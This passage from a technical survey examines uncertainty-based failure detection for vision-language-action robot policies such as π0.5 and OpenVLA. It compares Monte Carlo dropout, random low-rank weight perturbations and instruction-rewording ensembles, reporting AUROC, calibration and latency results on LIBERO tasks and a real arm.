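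Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For a small temperature $t$, $\tilde z$ is nearly always close to 1 (the unit drops out) or 0 (it stays). The entropy term now pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its influence fades as $N$ grows. In a test on noisy points from a straight line, networks with three hidden layers learned rates near 0.5 with ten points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic spread also fell with more data.

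The reply to the objection is right about the direction of the change, but its size is less certain. To reach a variance of 0.0001, the one-weight network would need a rate of 0.000025. A wide network can reach the same variance at a higher rate because it averages over many units. Osband and colleagues point out that learning the rate doesn't guarantee how quickly or how closely the result approaches exact Bayesian inference. The entropy term also has more weight in larger models, so it could keep the rates high in a VLA fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations. Learning the rate also requires training, which the method was supposed to avoid.

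### Which parts of a VLA have seen dropout?

The language model inside a VLA was probably never trained with dropout. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, but according to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, large language models no longer use dropout in pretraining, and the LLaMA paper reports none. These models are trained for about one pass over their data, so they hardly overfit. In the paper's experiments with BERT and two Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the versions pretrained without dropout were better at language modelling, grammar and question answering, so developers have little reason to use it again. Lee and Har write that the lack of dropout in training limits its direct use in pretrained VLAs.

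Fine-tuning is different because it repeats a small dataset many times, and Liu, Bauer and Manning switched dropout on for it. A VLA can therefore have a dropout rate of zero in its backbone and a higher rate in its action head or LoRA adapters. No survey seems to cover these rates across current VLAs, so engineers have to check each policy's configuration and training code.

A dropout rate of zero is easy to miss in a flow-matching policy, because the action chunks still differ between passes if each pass draws new noise. This variation looks like the effect of Monte Carlo dropout but comes only from action sampling. If every pass used the same noise, the uncertainty score would be exactly zero and the mistake would be obvious.

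### Adding masks to a trained network

In *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Ledda, Fumera and Roli studied the effects of adding dropout only after training. They credit the idea to Loquercio and colleagues, who in 2020 switched dropout on only at inference and combined it with a separate estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

If a network was trained without dropout, the uncertainty score from switching it on partly reflects which weights training happened to reach. Suppose a network has two inputs that always equal 2, and the correct output is 2. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit perfectly, and so do weights of 10 and −9. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 gives the first pair an output variance of 0.22 and the second a variance of 80, although the data and the predictions without dropout are identical. Training with dropout adds this variance to the squared error,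 which would lead to two weights of about 0.47.

Cancellation between large contributions also explains why only small dropout rates may be usable. If a unit adds up 4,096 contributions that are randomly +1 or −1, the sum is typically around 64 in size. In a single layer, a dropout rate of 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 21, a third of the sum's typical size. A rate of 0.001 reduces the noise to 3% of that size.

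Ledda, Fumera and Roli expected a narrow range of useful dropout rates, because high rates ruin the predictions and very low ones produce hardly any spread. On eight small regression datasets, dropout added after training did well and gave lower errors on average than training with dropout, which made these tiny networks underfit. The results were worse for a convolutional network that counts people in images. Its error rose exponentially as the rate increased from 0.001 to 0.5, so the researchers limited the rate to between 0.001 and 0.01. Even in that range, the error rose on three of five datasets.

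Ledda and colleagues make such a small spread usable by multiplying every variance by the same constant, the average ratio of squared error to variance on held-out data. This makes the variances more realistic but doesn't improve a failure alarm, because the scores keep their ranking and the threshold scales with them. For an alarm, the important question is whether the spread rises in unfamiliar scenes, which they left for future work.

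Transformers can also lose accuracy when dropout is switched on at inference. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 text models, with 4 to 355 million parameters, to decide whether an answer or a continuation was correct, then ran 100 passes with dropout over 200 test questions. At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the models were less accurate than with dropout off. Accuracy in the worst case fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing. Model size did not predict which models stayed accurate. Several of the model families had been pretrained with dropout, so the study did not cleanly test adding it after training, and a backbone trained without dropout may do worse.

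At a higher dropout rate of 0.6, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on factual questions but by only one on everyday reasoning. Even the five best models at the lower rate got only 46% to 67% of the reasoning questions right, so there was little accuracy to lose, and the small drop does not show that reasoning is robust to dropout.

### Choosing where and how long to apply the masks

The original theory of Monte Carlo dropout requires masks before every weight layer, so a VLA would have to repeat nearly the whole call for each member. If only the action head has masks, all passes share the prefix, but the score misses uncertainty in how the model processes the image and instruction, as it does when adapters are placed only in the action head.

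*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence for this weakness. The researchers gave π0.5 specific, default and vague instructions for ten simulated tasks and estimated uncertainty by varying only the weights of its last layer. The uncertainty scores hardly changed with the wording. When they also connected the policy's image and instruction embeddings to the last layer, nearly all the scores rose as the instructions became vaguer. They did not test dropout, but masks near the end of the network would probably have the same problem.

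Applying dropout to the raw input seems unhelpful. In the regression tests in *Concrete Dropout*, the learned dropout rate for the input layer always fell to almost zero.

LoRA adapters offer a compromise. In the usual implementation, dropout masks only the input to the adapter:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\,\frac{m \odot x}{1-p}$$

A team that is already fine-tuning with adapters can train them with dropout and keep it on at inference. The variational argument then applies to the adapters, though not to the frozen backbone. This seems more defensible than adding dropout to a finished policy, but the sampled policies can differ only in what fine-tuning added.

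Standard dropout code draws new masks at every forward call and for every token. But in the variational argument, one mask represents one set of weights, so each ensemble member should keep its mask for the whole action chunk and every flow-matching step. Suppose a mask shifts the velocity by a random amount with variance $v$. If the mask stays the same for ten flow-matching steps, the shift in the finished chunk also has variance $v$. With a new mask at each step, the shifts partly cancel and the variance is only $v/10$.

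Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove a related result for BayesDiff, an estimator that treats the weights as independent at each step. The upper limit on its variance is inversely proportional to the number of steps. In a small example with 100 steps, BayesDiff reported 1/46 of the correct variance. It also ranked observations poorly. On simulated robot tasks, it correctly identified at most 40% of the most and least uncertain observations, compared with 77% to 93% for a method that tracks how the weights have shaped the action so far. A score with redrawn masks could misrank observations in the same way, and rescaling would not fix that. Outside robotics, *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) uses one mask for all time steps of a recurrent network for a similar reason, to keep its behaviour coherent over time.

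It also makes sense to keep the same masks between policy calls, as Lee and Har do with their random weight changes. Changes in the score then come from the observation and not from new masks, but averaging several readings no longer evens out an unlucky set of masks. Engineers can limit this problem by drawing the masks once and using them in calibration and every later rollout.

**Number of passes.** In the one-weight network, five passes have a 59% chance of never dropping the unit, in which case the estimated variance is zero. Large networks average over many units, but the estimate is still noisy. For normally distributed outputs, the relative standard error of a variance from $K$ passes is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% for five passes and 14% for 100. Averaging over the numbers in an action chunk reduces this error, but less than it would if they were independent. On an RTX 4090, 100 separate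 calls to compiled π0.5 would take 5.5 seconds.

The network should control the robot with dropout off, because a pass with dropout may be less accurate and averaging the passes is as risky as averaging ensemble members. If the dropout passes are used only to trigger an alarm, the success rate doesn't change. All passes should start from the same noise. The dropout rate must be low enough for the network to remain competent with dropout on, because disagreement among broken policies reveals little about the working one.

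### The evidence on robots

The idea of using a policy's uncertainty to prevent failures predates today's VLAs. *Introspective Visuomotor Control* (2021) discusses dropout as a way to estimate uncertainty. It proposes monitoring the policy network and, when failure seems likely, guiding the robot towards states where the network is more confident.

As of December 2026, there is no known published test of Monte Carlo dropout on a VLA, so there are no detection or latency figures to report. In recent comparisons, Lee and Har tested their method against four others, and Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested theirs against five, but none of those other methods used dropout.

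The closest substitute that has been tested is the last-layer method of Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues. Like dropout, it works with a single policy that has already been trained, but it takes the spread of the weights from a Laplace approximation. That spread normally narrows as data accumulate, which avoids the main objection to a fixed dropout rate. Fitting the approximation takes one pass over the training data.

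The method was tested with π0.5 on nine LIBERO tasks that the policy had not been trained on, with thresholds set from 20 rollouts per task. The better of its two versions classified 79% of rollouts correctly, and its alarms came on average after 47% of the maximum rollout length. Each score took 1.85 seconds on an A100, and even the fastest of the five competing methods took 0.5 seconds. A few batched passes with dropout masks only in the action head should be much faster, but nobody has shown that they would detect failures equally well.

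## Can random changes to the weights replace training several members?

Monte Carlo dropout creates members by switching units off, which may disrupt a policy trained without dropout. Lee and Har instead add random numbers to the weights of a trained policy, a method they call perturbation-based failure detection (PFD). Each member is the same policy with a different random change, so creating members requires no additional training.

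### How a random member is made

For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, member $k$ uses

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^\top$$

where $A^{(k)}$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, $B^{(k)}$ has $d_{\text{in}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The product has the same form as a LoRA adapter, with random numbers in place of learned ones. The number $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change.

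The factor $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$ keeps the change from growing with the width of the matrix. Suppose the input's entries have typical size $q$. Multiplying the input by $B^\top$ gives $r$ random sums of typical size $q\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, and multiplying those by $A$ gives numbers of about $q\sqrt{r\,d_{\text{in}}}$. The factor cancels the $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, so each output of the layer shifts by about $\sigma\sqrt{r}\,q$.

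The shift still grows with the rank. At the rank of 64 that Lee and Har use for π0.5, a strength of 0.6 shifts each output by about $4.8q$. At rank 16, the same strength would shift it by half as much, so strengths are comparable only at equal rank.

Lee and Har describe the members as local variations of the trained policy, but the formula does not guarantee that they stay close to it. With 16,384 inputs, the entries of the random change have a standard deviation of $0.6 \times 8/128 = 0.0375$. A random matrix with that many inputs would need entries of about 0.008 to preserve the typical size of its input. The members may still behave much like the original, because the trained weights may be larger than that and each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes the shift. One could check by letting a few members control the robot and counting their successes.

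Each transformer layer contains a small network, the MLP, that expands the representation of every token and then compresses it with a matrix called the down-projection. Lee and Har change this matrix in every layer of π0.5's vision-language part except the first. They leave the action head alone because they want to vary how the policy understands the scene. The score can therefore miss uncertainty about how to turn a well-understood scene into a motion, which is the opposite of what adapters in the action head miss.

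The change in the last layer probably has no effect on the action. In π0, the predecessor of π0.5, the vision-language part and the action head interact only through self-attention, according to *$\pi_0$* (2024). In each layer, the action head reads values computed before that layer's down-projection. If π0.5 works the same way, the action head never reads the output of the last down-projection, so only 16 of the 17 changes can affect the action.

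Each member keeps its random matrices for the whole rollout. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule in its comparison, because a score with fresh draws at every call would largely measure the effect of redrawing the matrices. The unchanged policy is one of the members and the only one that controls the robot, so the random changes cannot make the robot's actions worse.

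### What the low rank saves

π0 is built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google. Ji (2024), in *Gemma explained*, lists its layers: there are 18, and each down-projection turns 16,384 numbers into 2,048. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the same dimensions for a later policy of this family, and they fit the maximum rank of 2,048 that Lee and Har state for π0.5. The table compares a random change to every weight with a change of rank 64.

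| | Every weight | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers for one matrix | 33,554,432 | 1,179,648 |
| Random numbers for 17 matrices and four changed members | 2.28 billion | 80 million |
| Memory at two bytes per number | 4.6 GB | 0.16 GB |

The low-rank version needs 3.5% of the storage. The software can even store only the random seed and recreate the matrices when a rollout begins, which is not possible with trained adapters.

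### Results on shifted LIBERO tasks

Lee and Har's main test runs π0.5 on twelve suites from LIBERO-PRO, which has three versions of each of the four LIBERO suites. One version moves the objects to new positions, one changes the surroundings, and one changes the objects' colour, texture or size. The test used 500 rollouts per suite, or 6,000 in total, and PFD used five members.

They compared PFD with four other scores. Action sampling uses the same variance formula as PFD but varies the noise instead of the weights. ACE measures the entropy of the sampled gripper positions. The other two detect novelty in the policy's embeddings, its internal representations of the planned actions. PCA-KMeans measures the distance to the nearest cluster of embeddings from successful familiar rollouts. Random network distillation (RND) trains a small network to imitate a fixed random network on the same embeddings,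 and its error tends to grow on unfamiliar ones.

PFD had the highest average AUROC, at 0.866, compared with 0.843 for ACE and 0.814 for action sampling. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.760, compared with 0.712 for action sampling. The next table shows the AUROC in three of the suites with moved objects.

| Suite | Success rate | PFD | ACE | Action sampling | RND | PCA-KMeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
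| Spatial | 43.8% | 0.961 | 0.837 | 0.943 | 0.815 | 0.782 |
| Object | 21.0% | 0.640 | 0.428 | 0.484 | 0.604 | 0.369 |
| Goal | 32.8% | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.848 | 0.859 | 0.648 |

The comparison with action sampling is the most informative, because the two scores differ only in what varies between the members. PFD had the higher AUROC in all twelve suites. Going from two to five samples does not close the gap, as the AUROC of action sampling stays between 0.806 and 0.816. PFD reaches 0.852 with two members, the original policy and one changed copy, and gains little from the other three.

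PFD's lead over ACE is much less secure, since ACE had the higher AUROC in six of the twelve suites. PFD's average lead of 0.023 adds up to about 0.28 over all suites, but the Spatial and Object suites in the table alone contribute 0.34, so ACE was slightly ahead on average in the other ten. If those two suites are unusual, ACE would be a sensible first choice for π0.5 because it needs only repeated runs of the action head. However, its AUROC fell below 0.5 in the Object suite, which makes it hard to trust as an alarm.

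Random changes to the weights did better than varying the noise of one policy. The test did not include an ensemble of trained members, so it remains unknown whether random changes can match separately fine-tuned policies. Velocity-field disagreement reached a similar balanced accuracy (0.79) in LIBERO-Plus, but with a different policy, different shifts and a different threshold.

### How much of the result is rollout length?

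Lee and Har compute AUROC from the highest windowed average in each rollout. This maximum tends to be larger in rollouts that run to the time limit, as most failures in LIBERO do. Li and colleagues found that the number of policy calls alone separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 1.000 on the ordinary Spatial suite, where their OpenVLA-OFT policy needed a median of 13 calls for a success and 28 for a failure.

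Li and colleagues also tested a method related to PFD that adds random noise to the policy's hidden activations (Keller and colleagues describe Lee and Har's method the same way). It also reached an AUROC of 1.000 when scored over whole rollouts, but only 0.54 over the first five calls, which every rollout completes. That suite had only 14 failures, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a distracting mug in the scene, where 51 of 500 rollouts failed. The AUROC over the first five calls was then 0.51.

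The signal did appear later. Among rollouts that were still running at about the twelfth call, activation noise and a score based on the consistency of successive chunks reached 0.70 to 0.79. These rollouts had all lasted equally long at that point, so their length can't explain the result. By then, however, many successful rollouts are nearly finished.

These results do not refute PFD. Li and colleagues used another policy, tested one kind of shift and added noise to activations instead of weights. They also say they have not audited published detectors for the length problem. Lee and Har's own figures suggest that length does not fully explain the scores, because action sampling scored only 0.484 in the Object suite although its score has the same form. Comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the absolute values, since all five scores went through the same procedure.

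All 262 failures in the *RESCUE* (2026) data were timeouts, and correcting for rollout length reduced one monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. Lee and Har's results need the same correction to show how much PFD detects beyond a slow rollout.

PFD's alarms may also come too late to improve on a simple timer. On average they came 56% of the way through a failed rollout, compared with 49% for action sampling, although the two averages cover partly different suites. In the Spatial suite with moved objects, PFD's average was 69%. If successes in that suite are about as quick as those of Li and colleagues, most finish within half the time limit. A timer set to 60% of the limit would then catch every failure earlier than PFD's average alarm and stop few successes. An uncertainty score is worth computing mainly if it can warn of failure before such a timer does.

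### A green cup and a black cup

Lee and Har also tested PFD on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of picking up a green cup and putting it in a box, then replaced the green cup with a black one. The policy succeeded in 30 of 50 rollouts.

| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time, % of failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.948 | 0.908 | 60 |
| PFD | 0.862 | 0.825 | 51 |
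| PCA-KMeans | 0.822 | 0.733 | 51 |
| Action sampling | 0.803 | 0.800 | 48 |
| ACE | 0.716 | 0.725 | 33 |

With so few rollouts, an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.06. The test is therefore too small to show whether PFD is better than action sampling on this robot, though its result is consistent with the simulation results.

RND performed strongly here. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely correlated when a robot has only one task. But the black cup was new in every test rollout, so its colour alone cannot explain why failures scored higher than successes. More likely, failing attempts led the robot into situations that were missing from the successful green-cup rollouts, such as a closed gripper beside the cup. RND also raised its alarms the latest of the five methods, which fits this explanation.

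RND did much worse as an alarm in the tests by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, where it stopped 60% of the successful rollouts on a real arm. One difference is RND's input. The original version uses embeddings of the observation, according to *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026), whereas Lee and Har use embeddings from the last layer of the action tokens. A new object in the background may change the observation embeddings much more than the action-token embeddings. Even with the action-token embeddings, RND was inconsistent in simulation, with AUROCs from 0.542 to 0.968 across the LIBERO-PRO suites.

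### No training, but some failures

The description "training-free" fits PFD because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged and needs no extra network. Users still have to choose its strength, and the right value differs widely between policies.

| Policy and setting | Best strength | AUROC at that strength | Range with similar results |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 0.6 | 0.892 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
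| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-10 | 0.05 | 0.958 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| π0.5, real arm with green cup | 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

Some difference between π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT is unsurprising, because Lee and Har change the vision encoders in OpenVLA-OFT. The difference between the two π0.5 policies is more troubling. On the real arm, the AUROC fell to 0.655 at a strength of 0.2 and to 0.400, which is worse than guessing, at 0.3. An engineer who copied the strength of 0.6 from simulation would have used twice that. The real policy had different fine-tuning data and predicted 16 actions per chunk instead of ten, and either difference could have changed the best strength.

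Choosing the strength of the random changes required labelled failures, whereas action sampling had no comparable setting to tune. On the real arm, Lee and Har used 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts with the green cup, which they kept separate from the test. Ten failures are too few to distinguish the AUROCs at strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, but enough to rule out 0.3. In simulation, they chose the strength on the ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks and used it unchanged in all twelve shifted suites, so the main result does not come from tuning on the test data.

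Lee and Har criticise detectors that learn from labelled failures, because collecting failures can be expensive and unsafe. PFD needs far fewer failures because it fits only one number, the strength of the random change, instead of a classifier. But a robot that cannot be allowed to fail even ten times would need another way to choose that strength. One option is to borrow the rule from training-free Bayesianization and use the strongest change that keeps the error on held-out demonstrations within a set tolerance. Nobody seems to have tested whether this gives a good alarm.

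### Do random directions resemble a Bayesian posterior?

The formula for epistemic uncertainty averages over weights that are plausible given the training data, but PFD samples its weight changes without using that data. Lee and Har motivate this by arguing that versions of a policy with slightly different weights should agree where training has determined the policy's behaviour and disagree where it has not.

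A model with two weights shows what is missing. Suppose its 100 training examples all have the input (1, 0), so they determine the first weight and carry no information about the second. The prior variance of each weight and the variance of the noise in the data are all 1. The table compares three ways of estimating the variance of the model's output.

| | Familiar input (1, 0) | Unfamiliar input (0, 1) |
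|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Random change with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same random change, followed by more training | about 0 | 0.01 |

The posterior is a hundred times more uncertain about the unfamiliar input, while the random change gives both inputs the same uncertainty. Further training would undo the change to the first weight but not the second, so the unfamiliar input would correctly have the higher uncertainty. *TULiP* (2025) builds on this idea by estimating how much a network would still differ after being disturbed and trained further, without carrying out either step. PFD does not use the data to correct the random change.

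In a single layer of a VLA, PFD has the same weakness as in the small model. The typical shift depends on the size of the layer's input, not on whether the input is familiar. Any useful difference must arise in later layers, which may have learned to absorb small deviations in scenes like those in the demonstrations. PFD therefore measures something closer to sensitivity, meaning how much the action changes when something inside the network changes slightly. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (2019) explicitly uses sensitivity as a substitute for uncertainty to avoid retraining the network.

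A policy can be sensitive to small changes without lacking knowledge. Just before a grasp, for example, a tiny difference in the perceived position of the cup decides whether the gripper should close, so the score may rise even in a well-practised scene. A threshold set from successful rollouts allows for this but misses some weaker warnings.

Wang and Ji (2024) provide an argument for random changes in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network*. They show that with unlimited training data and under mild conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the trained weights, so small Gaussian noise can approximate it. The same result implies that the noise should shrink as the data grow. But fifty demonstrations of a cup are far from unlimited data, and Lee and Har set the noise strength by detection performance, so, like a fixed dropout rate, it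 doesn't automatically shrink with more data. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that treating pretrained weights as Gaussian random variables is useful even if they weren't trained for this purpose. That makes it more plausible that randomly changed policies remain competent, but competent policies don't necessarily disagree in the situations where they are likely to fail.

The best evidence for PFD is therefore that it ranks rollouts well. In one example from the Spatial suite with moved objects, π0.5 picked up the bowl and put it where the plate used to be. Members trained on the same demonstrations might all share this kind of memorised habit, yet PFD's score crossed the threshold before the failure. Random changes may weaken a habit that further training on the same demonstrations would preserve. If so, it is sometimes an advantage that the data does not correct these changes, though a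 single example cannot establish this.

### How long the extra members would take

Lee and Har report no latency for their offline evaluation, so any figure for a moving robot is an estimate. Waseem and Hassan measured 55 ms for an optimised π0.5 call on an RTX 4090. At that speed, five members run one after another would take about 275 ms (less if they share the vision encoder), plus a little for the random products. That fits between two calls if the robot executes ten actions at 20 Hz, which takes 500 ms. Lee and Har's RTX 3090 would be slower.

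OpenVLA-OFT has less time for extra members, because each one repeats nearly the whole call. Li and colleagues measured 101 ms for one call on an A100 and found that total time grows in proportion to the number of separate calls. Five members would take about 500 ms, which is longer than the 400 ms that a chunk of eight actions lasts at 20 Hz. Two members would take about 200 ms. For π0.5, two members already gave an average AUROC of 0.852, so an engineer with a tight time limit would lose little by stopping at two.

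## What does rephrasing the instruction measure?

A prompt ensemble keeps the policy's weights fixed and gives it several wordings of the same instruction, each acting as one ensemble member. Zollo and Zemel proposed the method for VLAs because "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" mean the same thing but can lead to different actions and confidence levels.

### Twenty wordings, one executed action

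Zollo and Zemel had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, write 20 rewordings of each LIBERO instruction. Where the original tells the robot to "pick up" a bowl and "place" it on a plate, the rewordings use "lift" and "set", or "grasp" and "move". For each rewording $i$, the policy computes a confidence $c^{(i)}$, which is the average probability of the action tokens it would choose. The prompt ensemble reports the mean:

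$$c = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} c^{(i)}$$

The robot follows only the original instruction, so the rewordings cannot change its success rate. The policy computes its confidence once, before the first action, when the time needed to run 20 wordings matters little, even if it has to process the images again for each one.

The main test covered OpenVLA on three LIBERO suites and three other token-based policies (NORA, UniVLA and MolmoAct) on one, with 500 rollouts each. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with the original instruction to the result with the prompt ensemble. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The last column, calculated from the success rates, gives the Brier score for using the average success rate as the confidence for every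 rollout.

| Policy and suite | Success rate | ECE | Log loss | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 → 0.053 | 0.533 → 0.477 | 0.1498 → 0.1449 | 0.1424 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 → 0.036 | 0.401 → 0.361 | 0.1076 → 0.1046 | 0.1056 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 → 0.116 | 0.707 → 0.620 | 0.2065 → 0.1974 | 0.1834 |
| NORA, Spatial | 89.4% | 0.099 → 0.092 | 0.386 → 0.376 | 0.1054 → 0.1046 | 0.0948 |
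| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 → 0.157 | 0.282 → 0.262 | 0.0644 → 0.0638 | 0.0272 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 86.0% | 0.113 → 0.114 | 0.625 → 0.583 | 0.1337 → 0.1338 | 0.1204 |

Log loss fell in all six settings, as did a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and success rate, which gives large gaps more weight. Ordinary ECE and the Brier score fell in five. ECE fell most for OpenVLA on the Spatial and Object suites, by about 40%, while no other policy improved by more than 7%. UniVLA succeeds in 97% of its rollouts, which leaves almost no room for overconfidence, so its ECE of 0.16 must come mainly from confidence that is too low. Averaging over wordings hardly corrected this.

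The gains for OpenVLA also appeared with other lists of rewordings. Zollo and Zemel generated two more lists that had to keep the words "pick" and "place", one of them with changes as small as possible. All three lists lowered ECE and log loss on all three suites. Zollo and Zemel also compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 wordings, and the error generally fell as the number of wordings grew.

### Better calibration, same alarm

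Suppose a policy starts four rollouts with confidences of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90, and two of them succeed. The average confidence is 0.925 and the success rate is 0.5, a gap of 0.425. If a prompt ensemble lowers the confidences to 0.55, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.50, the gap shrinks to 0.025. The ranking stays the same, so an alarm with a refitted threshold would stop the same rollouts. If the second and third rollouts were the successful ones, the AUROC is 0.5 before and after.

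A real prompt ensemble changes each confidence by a different amount, so it can also change the ranking, for better or worse. Zollo and Zemel do not report AUROC, but in five of the six settings the prompt ensemble has a higher (worse) Brier score than the constant, which cannot rank rollouts. This suggests that the ranking is poor but doesn't prove it, because the Brier score also penalises poor calibration. Zollo and Zemel also replaced each original confidence with the average for its setting, and the Brier score generally changed little. So before the first action, differences in confidence between rollouts seem to carry little information about which ones will fail.

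Temperature scaling and similar corrections also reduce overconfidence. They need only one pass of the policy, but unlike a prompt ensemble, they require a record of past successes and failures.

### Averaging confidence hides disagreement

The rewordings can also be used to measure how much the resulting actions differ, which averaging confidence does not capture. Suppose that under one wording the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to passing a bottle on the left and 0.1 to passing it on the right, and under another wording the reverse. Confidence is 0.9 under each wording, so the prompt ensemble's average confidence is also 0.9. Averaging the two distributions first gives each side a probability of 0.5, which shows that the policy has no settled preference.

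For $K$ wordings, where wording $k$ gives action token $a$ the probability $p_k(a)$, the two quantities always satisfy

$$\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_a p_k(a)$$

The right side is the confidence the prompt ensemble reports for one token. The left side is lower whenever no single token has the highest probability under every wording. The difference, 0.4 for the bottle, is a simple disagreement score, which the prompt ensemble discards.

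Such disagreement is common. Zollo and Zemel compared OpenVLA's first action under each rewording with its first action under the original instruction. All six motion numbers matched in only 13% of cases on Spatial, 43% on Object and 10% on Goal, while the gripper command matched in more than 99%. Most of the averaged confidences therefore belong to motions that the robot never made. The differences were small, however, averaging 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about three to six of the 256 steps into which OpenVLA divides that scale.

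Zollo and Zemel regard the variation between wordings as noise that averaging should cancel, whereas a disagreement score uses that variation to measure uncertainty. The score can warn of failures only if the variation is larger before them, which Zollo and Zemel did not test. It does not need token probabilities, so it would also work for policies that do not provide them. For a regression or flow-matching policy, one can compute the score with Lee and Har's variance formula, replacing the weight changes with different wordings and keeping the noise input the same for every wording.

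### Is this epistemic uncertainty?

Römer and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty over plausible weights, but in a prompt ensemble the weights $\theta$ are fixed. If $x$ stands for the scene and the meaning of the request, and $w$ for its wording, the variance of the action splits into

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, w, \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_w\big[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, w, \theta)\big]$$

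The second term on the right is the disagreement between wordings. The whole equation describes a single ensemble member, so by this definition the disagreement is not epistemic, however large it is.

The answer seems to be the opposite if we ask whether more relevant training data would reduce the disagreement, because training on more varied instructions makes policies less sensitive to wording. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that fine-tuning π0 on reworded instructions raised its success on naturally phrased requests by a relative 20%. It also cites a study in which seven wordings per task roughly halved the sensitivity.

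Disagreement between the actions a policy chooses under different wordings seems best described as sensitivity to wording. It can show that the training instructions were too uniform, but it is a poor guide to gaps in the training images. For example, a policy that has never seen a pot with a glass lid may reach straight for the inside of the pot under all 20 wordings. Policies can also rank differently on robustness to wording and robustness to visual changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Cosmos Policy ranked second for robustness to other changes but only fifth for success with reworded instructions.

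### When every wording gives the same wrong action

A policy that ignores its instruction will produce the same action however the instruction is reworded. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a policy given random letters instead of an instruction still made almost its usual motion. LIBERO-Plus, as Watts and Cui summarise it, found similar behavior across ten VLAs and reported that this accounted for much of their apparent robustness.

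A policy can also encode an instruction internally without following it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked policies for a visible object other than the one they associated with the scene. All the policies still mostly picked up the associated object. Simple classifiers could read the requested object from the policies' internal values, but this information had little influence on the motion. If such a policy has always picked up a bowl in a certain kitchen, it may reach for the bowl in response to all 20 phrasings of a request for the mug. The disagreement score would then be near zero, and the averaged confidence could be high.

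A policy may behave the same across wordings because it understands that they mean the same thing or because it ignores them, and testing rewordings alone cannot show which. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), the success rate of ACT, an imitation-learning policy, changed by less than 1% on average when the instructions were reworded. The researchers suspect that ACT ignores language. A good control is to give the policy an instruction for another task. If the action stays the same, agreement between rewordings is uninformative. π0.5 passes this check on the benchmark's two-armed tasks, where its success rate fell by 88% in relative terms with another task's instruction. But it also fell by 64% when the instructions were only reworded, nearly as much as the 72% drop with no instruction.

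Watts and Cui tested π0.5 with the original instructions, natural rewordings and deliberately convoluted ones. On LIBERO tasks that were part of its fine-tuning, convoluted wordings lowered success from 97% to 47%. On tasks outside its fine-tuning, the three kinds of wording gave success rates of 52%, 50% and 48%, which are statistically indistinguishable. Rewording therefore lowered success most where the policy normally succeeds, and hardly at all on unfamiliar tasks, where about half of the rollouts fail. An uncertainty score based on rewording would probably miss many of these failures, although similar success rates do not prove that the actions were the same, and a search for the best wording did raise success on the unfamiliar tasks to 66%.

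### When the wording itself breaks the policy

In other cases, a rewording that keeps the meaning sharply lowers the success rate of a policy that would have done well. Watts and Cui report that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every rollout when told to "fire up the stove" but in only 6% when told to "turn on the stove". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the same policy's success rate by 56 percentage points. For π0, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points, even though this version had already been trained on reworded instructions. These are the most extreme cases from a search through many pairs of wordings, so they do not show what a typical synonym does.

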